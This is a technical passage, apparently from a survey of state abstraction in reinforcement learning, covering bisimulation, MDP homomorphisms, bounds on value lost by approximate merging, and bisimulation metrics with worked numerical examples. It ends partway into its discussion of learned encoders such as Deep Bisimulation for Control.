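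Using the corridors as $B$ also separates the depot from the finished state, because the depot leads to the corridors with probability 1 and the finished state with probability 0. No further choice of $B$ splits any group of states. The reduced MDP has four states instead of six, and with a discount of 0.9 their optimal values are 10 for the doors, 9 for the corridors, 8.1 for the depot and 0 for the finished state.

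The corridors stay together even though they lead to the two doors with different probabilities, because the doors are in the same block. Merging the corridors but not the doors would not be a bisimulation. This MDP has exactly three bisimulations: merge nothing, merge the doors, or merge the doors and the corridors.

The algorithm never separates bisimilar states, which can be shown by induction on the splits. Suppose it has separated none so far. Then every block is a union of classes of the coarsest bisimulation, and two bisimilar states must have the same probability of entering any such union. If two states have different probabilities of entering a block $B$, they can't be bisimilar, so splitting them is correct. The number of splits grows at most linearly with the number of final blocks, and the number of checks grows at most quadratically.

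Dean and Givan also prove that splitting states into more blocks than necessary still yields an optimal policy, although the model is larger than it needs to be. This matters when a problem is given as a set of variables rather than a list of states. In their example, three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, give eight states. The reward is 1 when A is true and 0 otherwise. When A is false, its chance of becoming true depends on B. C affects neither the reward nor the other two variables. The algorithm needs only three blocks: "A", "not A but B", and "neither A nor B". A cruder method that can only drop whole variables removes C but must keep both A and B, which makes four blocks.

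When there are many variables, the crude method may be the practical choice. Dean and Givan show that finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard if logical formulas describe the blocks, even when that partition has a short description. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method is fast on all such problems. The difficulty comes from keeping the formulas in their simplest form.

### What survives the merge

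Bisimilar states have equal optimal values. They also have equal values under every policy that assigns the same action probabilities to all states merged together. An optimal policy for the reduced model is therefore also optimal in the original model when each original state uses the action probabilities of its merged state.

Bisimulation also preserves much that a value function leaves out. Under a lifted policy, the probability of passing through a given sequence of blocks is a product of block-to-block probabilities. Each of these is the same for every state in the block, so bisimilar states agree on the probability of every such sequence. They also agree on the whole distribution of returns, provided that rewards are fixed numbers. (The definition only compares expected rewards, so if rewards are random, merged states may differ in how widely they vary.)

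Bisimilar states therefore satisfy the same statements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, such as "with probability at least 0.95, the robot delivers the parcel before its battery runs out". The initial partition must take into account the facts in such a statement, called labels. Rewards alone don't distinguish the front door from the back door, so the reduced delivery model can't be used to calculate how often parcels arrive at the front. Anyone who needs to know this can label the front door in step 1. The algorithm then separates the doors and, one split later, the corridors, so all six states remain.

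Equal values alone don't give this guarantee. In one pair from the previous section, one state gives a reward of 9 now, and the other gives nothing now but 10 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, they have the same value under every policy, but "the agent receives a reward on the first step" is true of only one of them. The equality also depends on the discount factor, since at 0.5 the values are 9 and 5. Bisimulation doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a merge that satisfies it remains valid if that factor changes.

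### Telling states apart with formulas

Larsen and Skou proved that two states of a probabilistic process are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of a small logical language. Its main construct is $\langle a \rangle_p\, \varphi$, which means "after action $a$, the statement $\varphi$ holds with probability at least $p$". For an MDP, one adds basic statements about rewards, such as "continuing gives a reward of 10".

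In the delivery problem, the depot and the finished state give the same immediate rewards. This formula tells them apart:

$$\langle \text{continue} \rangle_1 \, \langle \text{continue} \rangle_1 \, (\text{continuing pays } 10).$$

The formula is true in a state when continuing for two steps is certain to bring the robot to a state where continuing gives a reward of 10. It is true at the depot and false once the job is finished. It has two nested steps because the algorithm needed two splits to separate these states.

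The theorem means that whenever someone wrongly merges two states that aren't bisimilar, some finite formula is true in one and false in the other. An engineer can read that formula as a description of an experiment that would reveal the difference. If no formula distinguishes two states, no experiment of this kind will distinguish them, however long it runs.

Desharnais and others showed that the language needs no word for "not". *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems* (2016) proves that "or" can also replace "and". This replacement fails for processes without probabilities. Having probabilities helps because the probabilities of $A$, of $B$ and of "$A$ or $B$" determine the probability of "$A$ and $B$".

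These results apply to processes in which each action has a single probability distribution over next states, as in an MDP. *Characterising Probabilistic Processes Logically* (2010) points out that richer languages are necessary when one action can have several possible distributions.

### Relabelling actions as well as states

Bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it misses symmetries that also swap actions. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) illustrates this with a gridworld that is symmetric about its diagonal. In a nine-cell version, the goal is in the top right corner, each move gives a reward of −1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Call the cell to the left of the goal A and the cell below it B. Going east from A reaches the goal, and so does going north from B.

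A and B are mirror images, but they are not bisimilar, because an agent going east from B bumps into the wall. No two of the nine cells are bisimilar.

An MDP homomorphism, a notion that Ravindran developed with Andrew Barto, solves this with two maps. The state map $f$ sends each ground state to an abstract state. For each ground state $s$, an action map $g_s$ translates the actions available there into abstract actions. The abstract rewards $r'$ and transition probabilities $p'$ must satisfy

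$$r'(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s,a), \qquad p'(x \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in x} p(s' \mid s,a)$$

for every abstract state $x$. If every $g_s$ leaves the actions unchanged, this is bisimulation again.

In the gridworld, $f$ merges each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal, which leaves six abstract states. The map $g_s$ keeps the actions unchanged for cells on one side of the diagonal, and swaps north with east and south with west for cells on the other. On the diagonal, north and east are equivalent, so $g_s$ sends both to one abstract action, and likewise for south and west. This reduces 36 state-action pairs to 18.

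To lift a policy, the agent looks up the abstract action for $f(s)$ and takes any action in $s$ that $g_s$ translates into it. If the abstract policy chooses "east" in the merged state {A, B}, the agent goes east from A and north from B. On the diagonal, it may go north, go east, or choose between them at random.

The lifted policy is optimal if the abstract one is. Suppose we give each ground pair $(s,a)$ the optimal value of the abstract pair $(f(s), g_s(a))$. By the two conditions, these values solve the ground Bellman equation, provided that every abstract action available in $f(s)$ has at least one counterpart in $s$. That equation has only one solution, so these are the optimal values of the ground pairs.

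The action map is as much a part of the new representation as the state map. If an engineer transfers the policy without the action map, the agent will go east from B and bump into the wall forever. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. An agent that merged those two situations without translating the action would move the wrong leg half the time.

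Symmetry is the easiest way to find a homomorphism, but homomorphisms can exist without it. Ravindran shows two similar MDPs that reduce to the same minimal model, although only one of them has symmetry.

### Which properties pass between a system and its abstraction

Researchers have usually proved separately that values, safety properties or distances between states survive an abstraction. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, look for a general rule. They consider properties that one can define by a condition on a single step:

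- A state is safe if nothing is wrong now and the next state is almost surely safe too.
- A state's value under a policy is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.
- Two states are bisimilar if they give the same observation now and their successors match.

They study maps that exactly preserve observations (including rewards) and one-step transition probabilities. They prove that these maps are the same as the abstractions that pass the model test, so each one merges states according to some bisimulation.

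One of the main result's two parts shows how to carry a property from the ground system to the abstract one. If a set of ground states satisfies the one-step condition for safety, then so does the set of abstract states that contain at least one of those ground states. This could fail for an arbitrary merge, but bisimilar states have the same future, so one safe member is enough to make the whole abstract state safe.

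The other part concerns checking a proposed property of the abstract system. Each ground state receives the label of its abstract state. If these labels satisfy the one-step condition in the ground system, the original labels satisfy it in the abstract system. This requires every abstract state to represent at least one ground state. Otherwise the abstract system could contain states whose behaviour can't be checked against any ground state.

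An engineer may well want to prove safety on the small model and rely on that proof for the real system. Under a fixed policy, the definition of bisimulation justifies this. A safe abstract state leads only to safe abstract states, and the ground states it represents have the same probabilities of entering each block. Those ground states therefore lead only to ground states whose abstract states are safe.

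Zhang and colleagues' framework also clarifies why equal value is a weaker kind of similarity than bisimulation. Although the value function has a one-step definition, the relation "has the same value as" does not, because a difference in immediate reward can be offset by a difference in expected future reward.

The theorems cover only exact maps, and Zhang and colleagues leave approximate versions and practical algorithms to future work. But they do give a reason to expect that training can find bisimulations. An encoder meets both conditions of the definition if its output is enough to predict exactly the reward and the distribution of its own next output. Predicting only the next observation doesn't guarantee this.

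### Merging histories and planning with skills

Bisimulation assumes that the agent observes the full state. If the agent doesn't, one can apply the same definition to histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. Two histories are equivalent if, for each action, they give the same expected reward and lead to each class of equivalent histories with the same probability.

An agent with a small memory can't exploit all the differences between histories. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, therefore merges two histories if no controller from a chosen family can tell them apart by what it observes afterwards. The family might contain all controllers with at most $m$ memory states over $T$ steps. Each family has a unique smallest abstraction of this kind. If the controllers may also use a clock, the abstraction exactly preserves the expected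 value of any objective that depends only on what the agent sees and does.

This guarantee doesn't extend to rewards that depend on something hidden. In Tiger, a standard test problem, the agent has to open one of two doors without seeing which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100, and opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can listen first, for a penalty of 1. For such rewards, Nixon gives only an upper bound on the error and describes it as vacuous for Tiger.

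Huang and colleagues change the actions instead. Their agent plans with skills, which are options in the sense of the previous section, or packaged behaviours that run for several steps. In their example of driving to a grocery store, a driver who plans one turn at a time has to keep track of the current lane, but one with a reliable "drive to the store" skill can leave the lane out of the plan because the skill handles it.

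They call their relation a temporally abstract bisimulation. Two histories may merge if they meet three conditions:

- The same skills are available.
- Each skill earns the same expected discounted reward while it runs.
- Each skill has the same discounted probability of ending in each class.

The discounting in the last condition accounts for skills of varying length, since arriving later is worth less. An optimal policy on the merged histories is optimal among all policies that choose from these skills. It may be worse than the best policy on primitive actions if the skills are poor.

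Huang and colleagues also prove that a relation that works for a set of skills still works for any skills made by running them one after another. The coarsest relation for the longer skills therefore merges at least as much as the coarsest relation for the shorter ones.

They tested this idea on navigation tasks, including one in which a simulated four-legged "ant" robot walks through a maze. They trained separate models with skills lasting 5, 10, 16 or 20 steps and limited how many bits the abstract state could carry. When the limit was loose, all skill lengths did about equally well. As it tightened, the 5-step planner failed first and the 20-step planner last.

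Huang and colleagues trained a second network to recover parts of the ant's state from the abstract states, to see what those contained. One 20-step model used 56 bits, and the network recovered the ant's position from its abstract states with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A 5-step model used 121 bits, but the $R^2$ was only 0.90. For the same number of bits, the abstract states for longer skills kept less information about joint angles and velocities.

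This agrees with the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the theorem is about longer skills composed of shorter ones, whereas each model learned its skills independently. Successful planning also doesn't show that the learned states meet the three conditions exactly. On six tasks from the OGBench benchmark, the method averaged 60% success, compared with 71.3% for the best competitor, so coarser states alone didn't make it the best planner.

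### Why exact bisimulation is fragile

Suppose the back door in the delivery example gives a reward of 10.001 instead of 10. The doors' rewards now differ, so the algorithm puts them in separate blocks. The corridors lead to the front door with probabilities 1 and 0.5, so the algorithm separates them too. Each of the six states is now in its own block, even though the corridors' values, 9 and 9.00045, are nearly equal.

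Small differences in transitions have a similar effect. If the robot breaks down once in a thousand trips through the east corridor, the corridors are no longer bisimilar. This problem is almost unavoidable when an engineer estimates the model from data, because two estimated probabilities are rarely exactly equal.

Bisimulation metrics measure how far two states are from being bisimilar, so states with small differences can be merged, but allowing these differences makes the search for a smaller model harder. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent, but prove that finding the smallest model within a tolerance of $\epsilon$ is NP-hard.

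Bisimulation also depends on the reward function and the set of actions. If every reward is zero, all states are bisimilar and the problem shrinks to a single state, however complicated its dynamics. If the customer later offers a bonus for front-door deliveries, the two doors are no longer bisimilar, and an agent that has merged them can't represent the difference. Adding an action can have the same effect. Suppose the robot becomes able to ring a bell, and only the front door has one. If ringing it changes the rewards the robot receives, the doors can no longer be merged, even if the old rewards stay the same. Removing an action never makes a valid merge invalid.

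One precaution is to require the same merge to work for several rewards. Huang and colleagues do this for goal-reaching tasks, where each goal defines its own reward but the dynamics stay the same. Their encoder isn't given the goal, so at the optimum of their training objective it yields one abstraction valid for every training goal. This abstraction has to keep every distinction that matters for any of those goals, so it generally merges fewer states than an abstraction built for one goal.

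## How much value is lost when merged states are only similar

When values or probabilities are estimated from data, two states almost never match exactly, so the exact tests allow few merges. An engineer can instead merge states that nearly pass a test and bound the reward the agent can lose. Most of the bounds below concern re-planning, and compare the optimal policy of the ground MDP with the policy that a planner finds in the abstract MDP and lifts back to the ground MDP. Except in the running examples, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state has a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount of 0.9.

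### Similar action values

Suppose $\phi$ merges states only if their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every action. Abel and colleagues prove that the lifted policy $\pi_\phi$ then satisfies, in every ground state $s$,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The action values in the abstract MDP are nearly right. Averaging over merged states shifts an action's value by at most $\epsilon$, and errors in the values of later states add at most $\gamma$ times the largest error $\delta$. So $\delta \le \epsilon + \gamma\delta$, which gives $\delta \le \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
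2. The planner's choice is nearly optimal. It can overrate the action it picks by $\delta$ and underrate the best action by $\delta$, so its pick is worth at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ less than the best action.
3. The agent may lose this much at every step. Discounting these losses and adding them up multiplies the figure by $1/(1-\gamma)$ once more.

(Abel and colleagues prove the first step by a longer induction, with the same result.)

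At a discount of 0.9 the bound is $200\epsilon$. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.05. At a discount of 0.99 the largest possible value is 100, but the bound is already uninformative at $\epsilon = 0.005$. For the bound to be informative there, merged values must agree to within one part in 20,000 of that maximum.

The true loss can be far smaller than the bound. In the running example, suppose action a in $s_1$ gives a reward of $2+\epsilon$ instead of 10, and action b in $s_0$ gives slightly more than 0 instead of 1. The planner still chooses b after the merge, but the agent now loses just under $0.9\epsilon$ rather than $200\epsilon$, because the merge causes only one wrong decision. The loss gets near the bound only in problems where the merge causes a wrong decision at every step for a long time.

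The condition has to cover every action. Suppose merged states only share a best action whose value agrees to within $\epsilon$, an approximate version of the action-and-value test. The second step then holds only on average over the merged states. If one of these states has a weight of one in a million, a tiny error elsewhere can make the agent prefer an action that is nearly optimal in the others but worthless in that one. The agent then loses all the value at stake whenever it reaches that state, however small $\epsilon$ is.

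Abel and colleagues also measured actual losses in five small problems at a discount of 0.95, where the bound is $800\epsilon$. They solved each problem, merged states greedily in random order, and re-planned. In the taxi problem, the agent lost nothing at $\epsilon = 0.02$, where the bound allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Its value fell sharply once $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.025. They attribute this to the task's single goal, since an agent that lacks the information to reach it collects no reward. In a random MDP with 100 states, no two states had identical $Q^*$ values, so exact merging removed no states. As $\epsilon$ grew, both the number of states and the agent's value declined smoothly, because the problem had many near-optimal policies.

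### Merging when the abstract process is not Markov

The first bound restricts only $Q^*$, so merged states may have quite different rewards and transitions. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, also drops the assumption that the environment is an MDP. His $\phi$ maps whole histories of observations, rewards and actions to a finite set of abstract states. He averages over the histories within each abstract state to get a surrogate MDP, much as one averages over merged ground states. The surrogate's solution approximately solves the original problem if the original solution is approximately a function of the abstract state, even if the process the agent experiences through $\phi$ is not even roughly Markov.

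A pair of states from the five tests shows how this can work. Every action pays 9 at once in $s$, but 10 one step later in $t$. After a merge, what happens next depends on which of the two the agent is really in, so the process is not Markov. But with weight $w$ on $s$, the planner computes

$$9w + 0.9 \times 10\,(1-w) = 9,$$

which is correct for every $w$. The model is wrong about the next reward and about the next state, and the two errors cancel.

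Hutter derives a limit on the number of abstract states that holds for every environment. To estimate such a limit roughly, we can divide the range of each action's value into intervals of width $\epsilon$ and merge all histories whose action values fall into the same intervals. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1, the first bound requires $\epsilon = 0.005$. This gives 2,000 intervals per action and at most four million abstract states, even if the environment has infinitely many histories. Each additional action multiplies this maximum by 2,000.

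This proves that a small representation exists but doesn't provide it, since sorting histories this way requires knowing $Q^*$. Hutter leaves open whether the result can lead to better algorithms, but suggests that it may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well on problems that aren't MDPs. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, supports this by proving that Q-learning converges in non-Markov processes when all histories within an abstract state have the same $Q^*$. Three abstract states are enough for one of his test problems, even though it depends on the complete history. He also extends Hutter's guarantees to maps that relabel actions.

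None of this justifies the merge in the running example. The $Q^*$ values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ by 8, so $Q^*$ is not even approximately a function of the merged state.

### Similar rewards and transitions

An engineer who hasn't solved the problem can compare one-step models instead. Suppose that, for every action, merged states have rewards within $\epsilon$ of each other and their probabilities of moving into each abstract state also differ by at most $\epsilon$. For this case, Abel and colleagues give the bound

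$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of ground states. With 100 states and a discount of 0.9 this is about $180{,}000\epsilon$, so it is empty from about $\epsilon = 0.000055$. To estimate a probability near one half with a standard error that small, an engineer would need some 80 million samples of one action in one state.

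The bound is so weak because Abel and colleagues first convert differences between models into differences in $Q^*$ and then apply the first bound, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the conversion, they also overlook that states within an abstract state may differ in value. The final bound is still true because an older, tighter bound implies it.

That older bound is Ravindran and Barto's, for approximate MDP homomorphisms, which may relabel actions as well as merge states. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, derive it from a distance between states. In the form that Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, use, it reads

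$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(e_r + \frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{2(1-\gamma)}\, e_p\right).$$

Here $e_r$ is the largest difference between the reward of a ground state-action pair and that of its abstract counterpart. Similarly, $e_p$ is the largest sum, over all abstract states, of the differences between their transition probabilities. $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest abstract rewards.

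With $\Delta = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, the bound is $20e_r + 90e_p$ for any number of states. Even if an engineer merges 100 states into 50 and every probability is off by the full $\epsilon$, the bound is $4{,}520\epsilon$, about a fortieth of the previous figure.

Lee and colleagues apply the bound to agents that observe each state only after a delay. Such an agent must remember the actions it has taken since the last state it saw. With four actions and a delay of five steps, there are 1,024 possible action sequences for each observed state. Lee and colleagues merge combinations of observed state and remembered actions that give nearly the same probabilities for the current state, and the bound limits how much value is lost. If the environment is deterministic, the merge is exact and leaves no more abstract states than the environment had without the delay.

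A ground state can also belong to several abstract states at once. In a building, a doorway behaves partly like one room and partly like the next. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes*, give each ground state a fractional membership in one or more regions and predict its value from the corresponding mixture. The prediction is off by at most

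$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_r + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_P$ are the largest errors in rewards and transitions. (They measure the transition error as half the sum of the differences in probability.) For optimal values this requires that some action be optimal in every region to which a ground state belongs. If one room calls for going left and the other for going right, the doorway has no such action, and the bound covers only a fixed policy that acts consistently across the regions.

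### Episodes of fixed length

Many tasks have a fixed number of steps $H$ and no discounting. For these, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, define the representation scale of an abstraction as

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}}(\phi) = H\,\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\,\eta_P,$$

where $\eta_R$ is the largest difference in reward between merged states, and $\eta_P$ is the largest total difference in their probabilities of reaching the abstract states. The first term allows for a reward error at every step. The second is quadratic because a wrong transition can happen at any of $H$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it.

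Optimal values in the abstract model differ from the true ones by at most the scale, and the same bound applies to the values of any lifted policy. Re-planning can therefore lose at most twice the scale per episode. With $H = 10$ and both differences at 0.01, the scale is 0.6, so the loss is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10.

Kandemir and Çelikok state that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. They also show that in some MDPs, every agent that acts through $\phi$ loses at least an amount of this order per episode, however long it learns. An agent doesn't need to know the scale in advance. They show that two standard algorithms, which explore by overestimating the value of uncertain actions, can run unchanged on the abstract states and lose at most a constant multiple of the scale per episode, on top of the usual loss from learning.

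The running example is consistent with this. Without discounting, the old policy earns 10 and the policy re-planned after the merge earns 3, a loss of 7. The episode has two steps, the rewards in $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ by 8, and both states lead to the end, so the scale is 16. Tightness concerns only the worst problem with given values of $\eta_R$ and $\eta_P$. In the harmless variant of the example, where action b in $s_0$ has reward −1, the scale is still 16.

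### The bisimulation metric

The bounds so far use a single tolerance for a whole abstraction. A bisimulation metric gives each pair of states its own distance, so an engineer can see which merges are risky. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, introduced it for MDPs. In the version that Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, uses, the distance satisfies

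$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl[\, |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid t,a)\bigr) \Bigr].$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. The first distribution can be pictured as piles of earth lying on the states, and the second as holes of the same total size. Moving a unit of earth from $s'$ to $t'$ takes $d(s',t')$ units of work, and $W_d$ is the least total work needed to fill the holes. If both outcomes are certain, $W_d$ is the distance between the two next states.

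The definition is circular, because $W_d$ depends on $d$. One can solve it by setting all distances to zero, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new $d$, and repeating. The first round gives the largest difference in immediate reward, and each later round looks one step further ahead. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the distances converge to the equation's only solution, called its fixed point. At the fixed point, the distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

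In the running example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ both lead to the end of the episode, so the Wasserstein term is zero. Their rewards differ by 8 for action a and by 0 for action b, so $d(s_1,s_2) = 8$.

In the delivery robot example, exact bisimulation separated all six states once the reward at the back door was 10.001 instead of 10. Under the metric, the distance between the doors is only 0.001. The west corridor always leads to the front door, and the east corridor leads to each door with probability 0.5, so matching the two distributions means moving half a unit of probability a distance of 0.001. The distance between the corridors is therefore $0.9 \times 0.0005 = 0.00045$, and an engineer can merge them with little risk.

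Ferns and her co-authors prove that the metric bounds differences in optimal value:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t).$$

The proof is by induction on the rounds. If values differ by no more than the distances after one round, then expected next values differ by no more than the Wasserstein distance, so the inequality also holds after the next round. Both sides are 8 for $s_1$ and $s_2$ and 0.00045 for the corridors, so the bound can be exact. (The original version weights rewards by $1-\gamma$, which multiplies every distance by that factor and keeps it between 0 and 1.)

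Ferns and colleagues merge states by picking some as seeds and grouping every other state with a seed within distance $\epsilon$. The value of each group in the abstract MDP is then within $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value of its members. This bounds the error in predicted values, not the loss from re-planning. The same argument shows that, for every action, $Q^*$ differs by at most $d(s,t)$ between states $s$ and $t$, so states in one group have action values within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Abel and colleagues' first bound then limits the loss from re-planning to $4\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

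The main drawback of the metric is its computation time, which grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states takes more than sixteen times as long. Ferns and colleagues tried a variant that replaces $W_d$ with total variation distance, which measures how much probability must move but not how far. On a 5 × 5 grid, it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. At high discount factors, however, it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance grew. For the two corridors, this variant counts half of the probability as misplaced, even though the doors are nearly identical.

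The metric can also be too pessimistic, because it takes the largest difference over all actions, including actions no sensible agent would choose. Castro gives an example with a discount of 0.9 in which the best action is $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other. Both states have an optimal value of $10K$, where $K$ can be any reward, but the metric places them $10K$ apart.

Taylor and colleagues solve this problem with a lax metric, which compares each action with the most similar action in the other state, whatever its label. Under this metric, the distance between Castro's two states becomes zero. The lax distance is never larger than the ordinary one and still bounds the difference in $V^*$. States at distance zero are exactly those that some MDP homomorphism can merge. For the same merging tolerance, the lax metric's guarantee is twice as loose, so a fair comparison uses half the tolerance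 for the lax metric.

Taylor and colleagues compared the lax and ordinary metrics on a cross-shaped map with four arms of six cells each and a reward at the centre. The lax metric reduced the 25 cells to six or seven groups, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. The ordinary metric needed a larger tolerance and tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently. But the lax metric still depends on the worst match among all actions, so a useless action with no good counterpart can keep two similar states apart.

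### Distances that hold for only one policy

Castro's remedy for pessimism is to consider only what a given policy $\pi$ does:

$$d^\pi(s,t) = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\bigl(p^\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, p^\pi(\cdot \mid t)\bigr),$$

where $r^\pi$ and $p^\pi$ are the rewards and transitions averaged over the policy's choice of action. This is cheaper, since there is no maximum over actions and the agent's own experience supplies the data. If transitions and policy are both deterministic, even the Wasserstein distance reduces to a distance between two next states. Researchers therefore often use variants of it to train encoders. For random transitions, *MICo* (2021) points out that practical algorithms had been limited to special cases such as Gaussian transitions.

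Castro proves that $|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d^\pi(s,t)$. The bound covers only values under $\pi$, so it doesn't justify re-planning after states are merged. In the running example, the policy that chooses b everywhere earns nothing in $s_1$ or $s_2$, so $d^\pi(s_1,s_2) = 0$, although they are 8 apart under the full metric. Merging them on this evidence and re-planning gives a policy worth 2.8 instead of 9.

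Merging states at distance zero can lose value even when $\pi$ is the optimal policy. Suppose action a gives a reward of 10 in $s$ and 0 in $t$, action b gives 0 in $s$ and 10 in $t$, and the episode then ends. The optimal policy gets 10 in both states, so the distance between them under that policy is zero. But after a merge the agent has to act the same way in both, so it can no longer follow the optimal policy or get 10 in both states.

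A similar caution applies to bounds that weight errors by how often they matter. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two models under a fixed policy and average the errors over the states it visits. If the average errors are $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transitions, the policy's expected return differs between the models by at most

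$$\frac{2\varepsilon_r + \gamma\,V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_p}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

with $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value. At a discount of 0.9, a reward error of 1 in a state that accounts for one visit in a thousand adds 0.01 to this bound. A worst-case bound would add 10.

The averages change when the policy does. In the running example, the old policy never visits $s_2$, so a model that gives the merged state the rewards of $s_1$ has no error by this measure. Yet re-planning with that model still leads to $s_2$.

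Mustakim and Lehnert also account for a benefit of merging that most loss bounds leave out, which is that the agent has fewer things to learn. Their bound includes both this benefit and the model error that merging adds. Their example is a game on an infinite grid in which the agent learns only whether each step took it closer to a goal. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough for near-optimal play. An agent that learns them from starting points within three steps of the goal can use them at any distance, whereas one that memorises positions has no experience of the distant ones.

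### Distances between two MDPs

Engineers often want to reuse an old policy in a changed environment or with a new set of states. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the metric to this case. The definition is the same, except that $s$ and $t$ belong to different MDPs with the same actions. The distance again bounds the difference between the optimal values of $s$ and $t$. It also obeys a triangle inequality, so one can bound the distance between an original MDP and an approximate one by adding their distances to a third. This makes it possible, for example, to treat errors from merging and errors from limited data separately.

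To transfer a policy, one needs a map $f$ from each new state to an old state whose action the agent will copy. Tao and colleagues prove that the largest loss in the new MDP is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{t}\, d(f(t),t) \;+\; \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_{\text{old}},$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the most the policy lost in the old MDP. At a discount of 0.9 this is 20 times the largest distance plus 19 times the old loss. The first factor means that $f$ should send each new state to the nearest old one. The second can be far too pessimistic. If the two MDPs are identical and $f$ changes nothing, the policy loses exactly what it lost before, but the bound allows 19 times as much.

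The distances can be hard to compute, so Tao and colleagues also give a simpler bound for two MDPs with the same states. If rewards are unchanged and at most 1% of the probability moves to other states after any action, each state is within 0.9 of its counterpart by this bound. The transfer bound is then 18 even for a policy that was optimal before the change, which is uninformative because values cannot exceed 10. The simpler bound is therefore useful only when the change is very small.

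The same method tightens some bounds on the error from merging states. If each state takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative at most $\epsilon$ away, the optimal values change by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is half of an earlier bound. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on the error in the distances falls from $58\epsilon$ to $20\epsilon$.

Tao and colleagues tested the results on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. The transfer bound always held, but the actual loss sometimes exceeded an earlier measure of similarity between MDPs that had been proposed without a proof. Nearly all their bounds contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or worse, so they grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. They leave open how to define such a metric for tasks where the agent maximises average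 reward over an unlimited time.

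## How closely learned encoders meet the conditions

The bounds so far apply to a map $\phi$ that somebody has written down. In many current systems, $\phi$ is a neural network's encoder, which outputs a vector of numbers called a latent state. Two observations count as merged if their latent states are equal or nearly equal. Nobody specifies which observations to merge. This is determined by training, which adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from what the designer wants.

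*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) sorts the training methods into six classes. The two that matter most here are metric-based methods, which shape the distances between latent states, and auxiliary-task methods, which train the encoder on extra predictions.

### Matching distances to a bisimulation metric

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It aims to make the distance between two latent states equal to the bisimulation distance between the observations behind them. The algorithm stores its experience, draws random pairs of stored steps $i$ and $j$, and reduces the loss

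$$J(\phi) = \Bigl( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\bigl(\hat p(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat p(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\bigr) \Bigr)^2.$$

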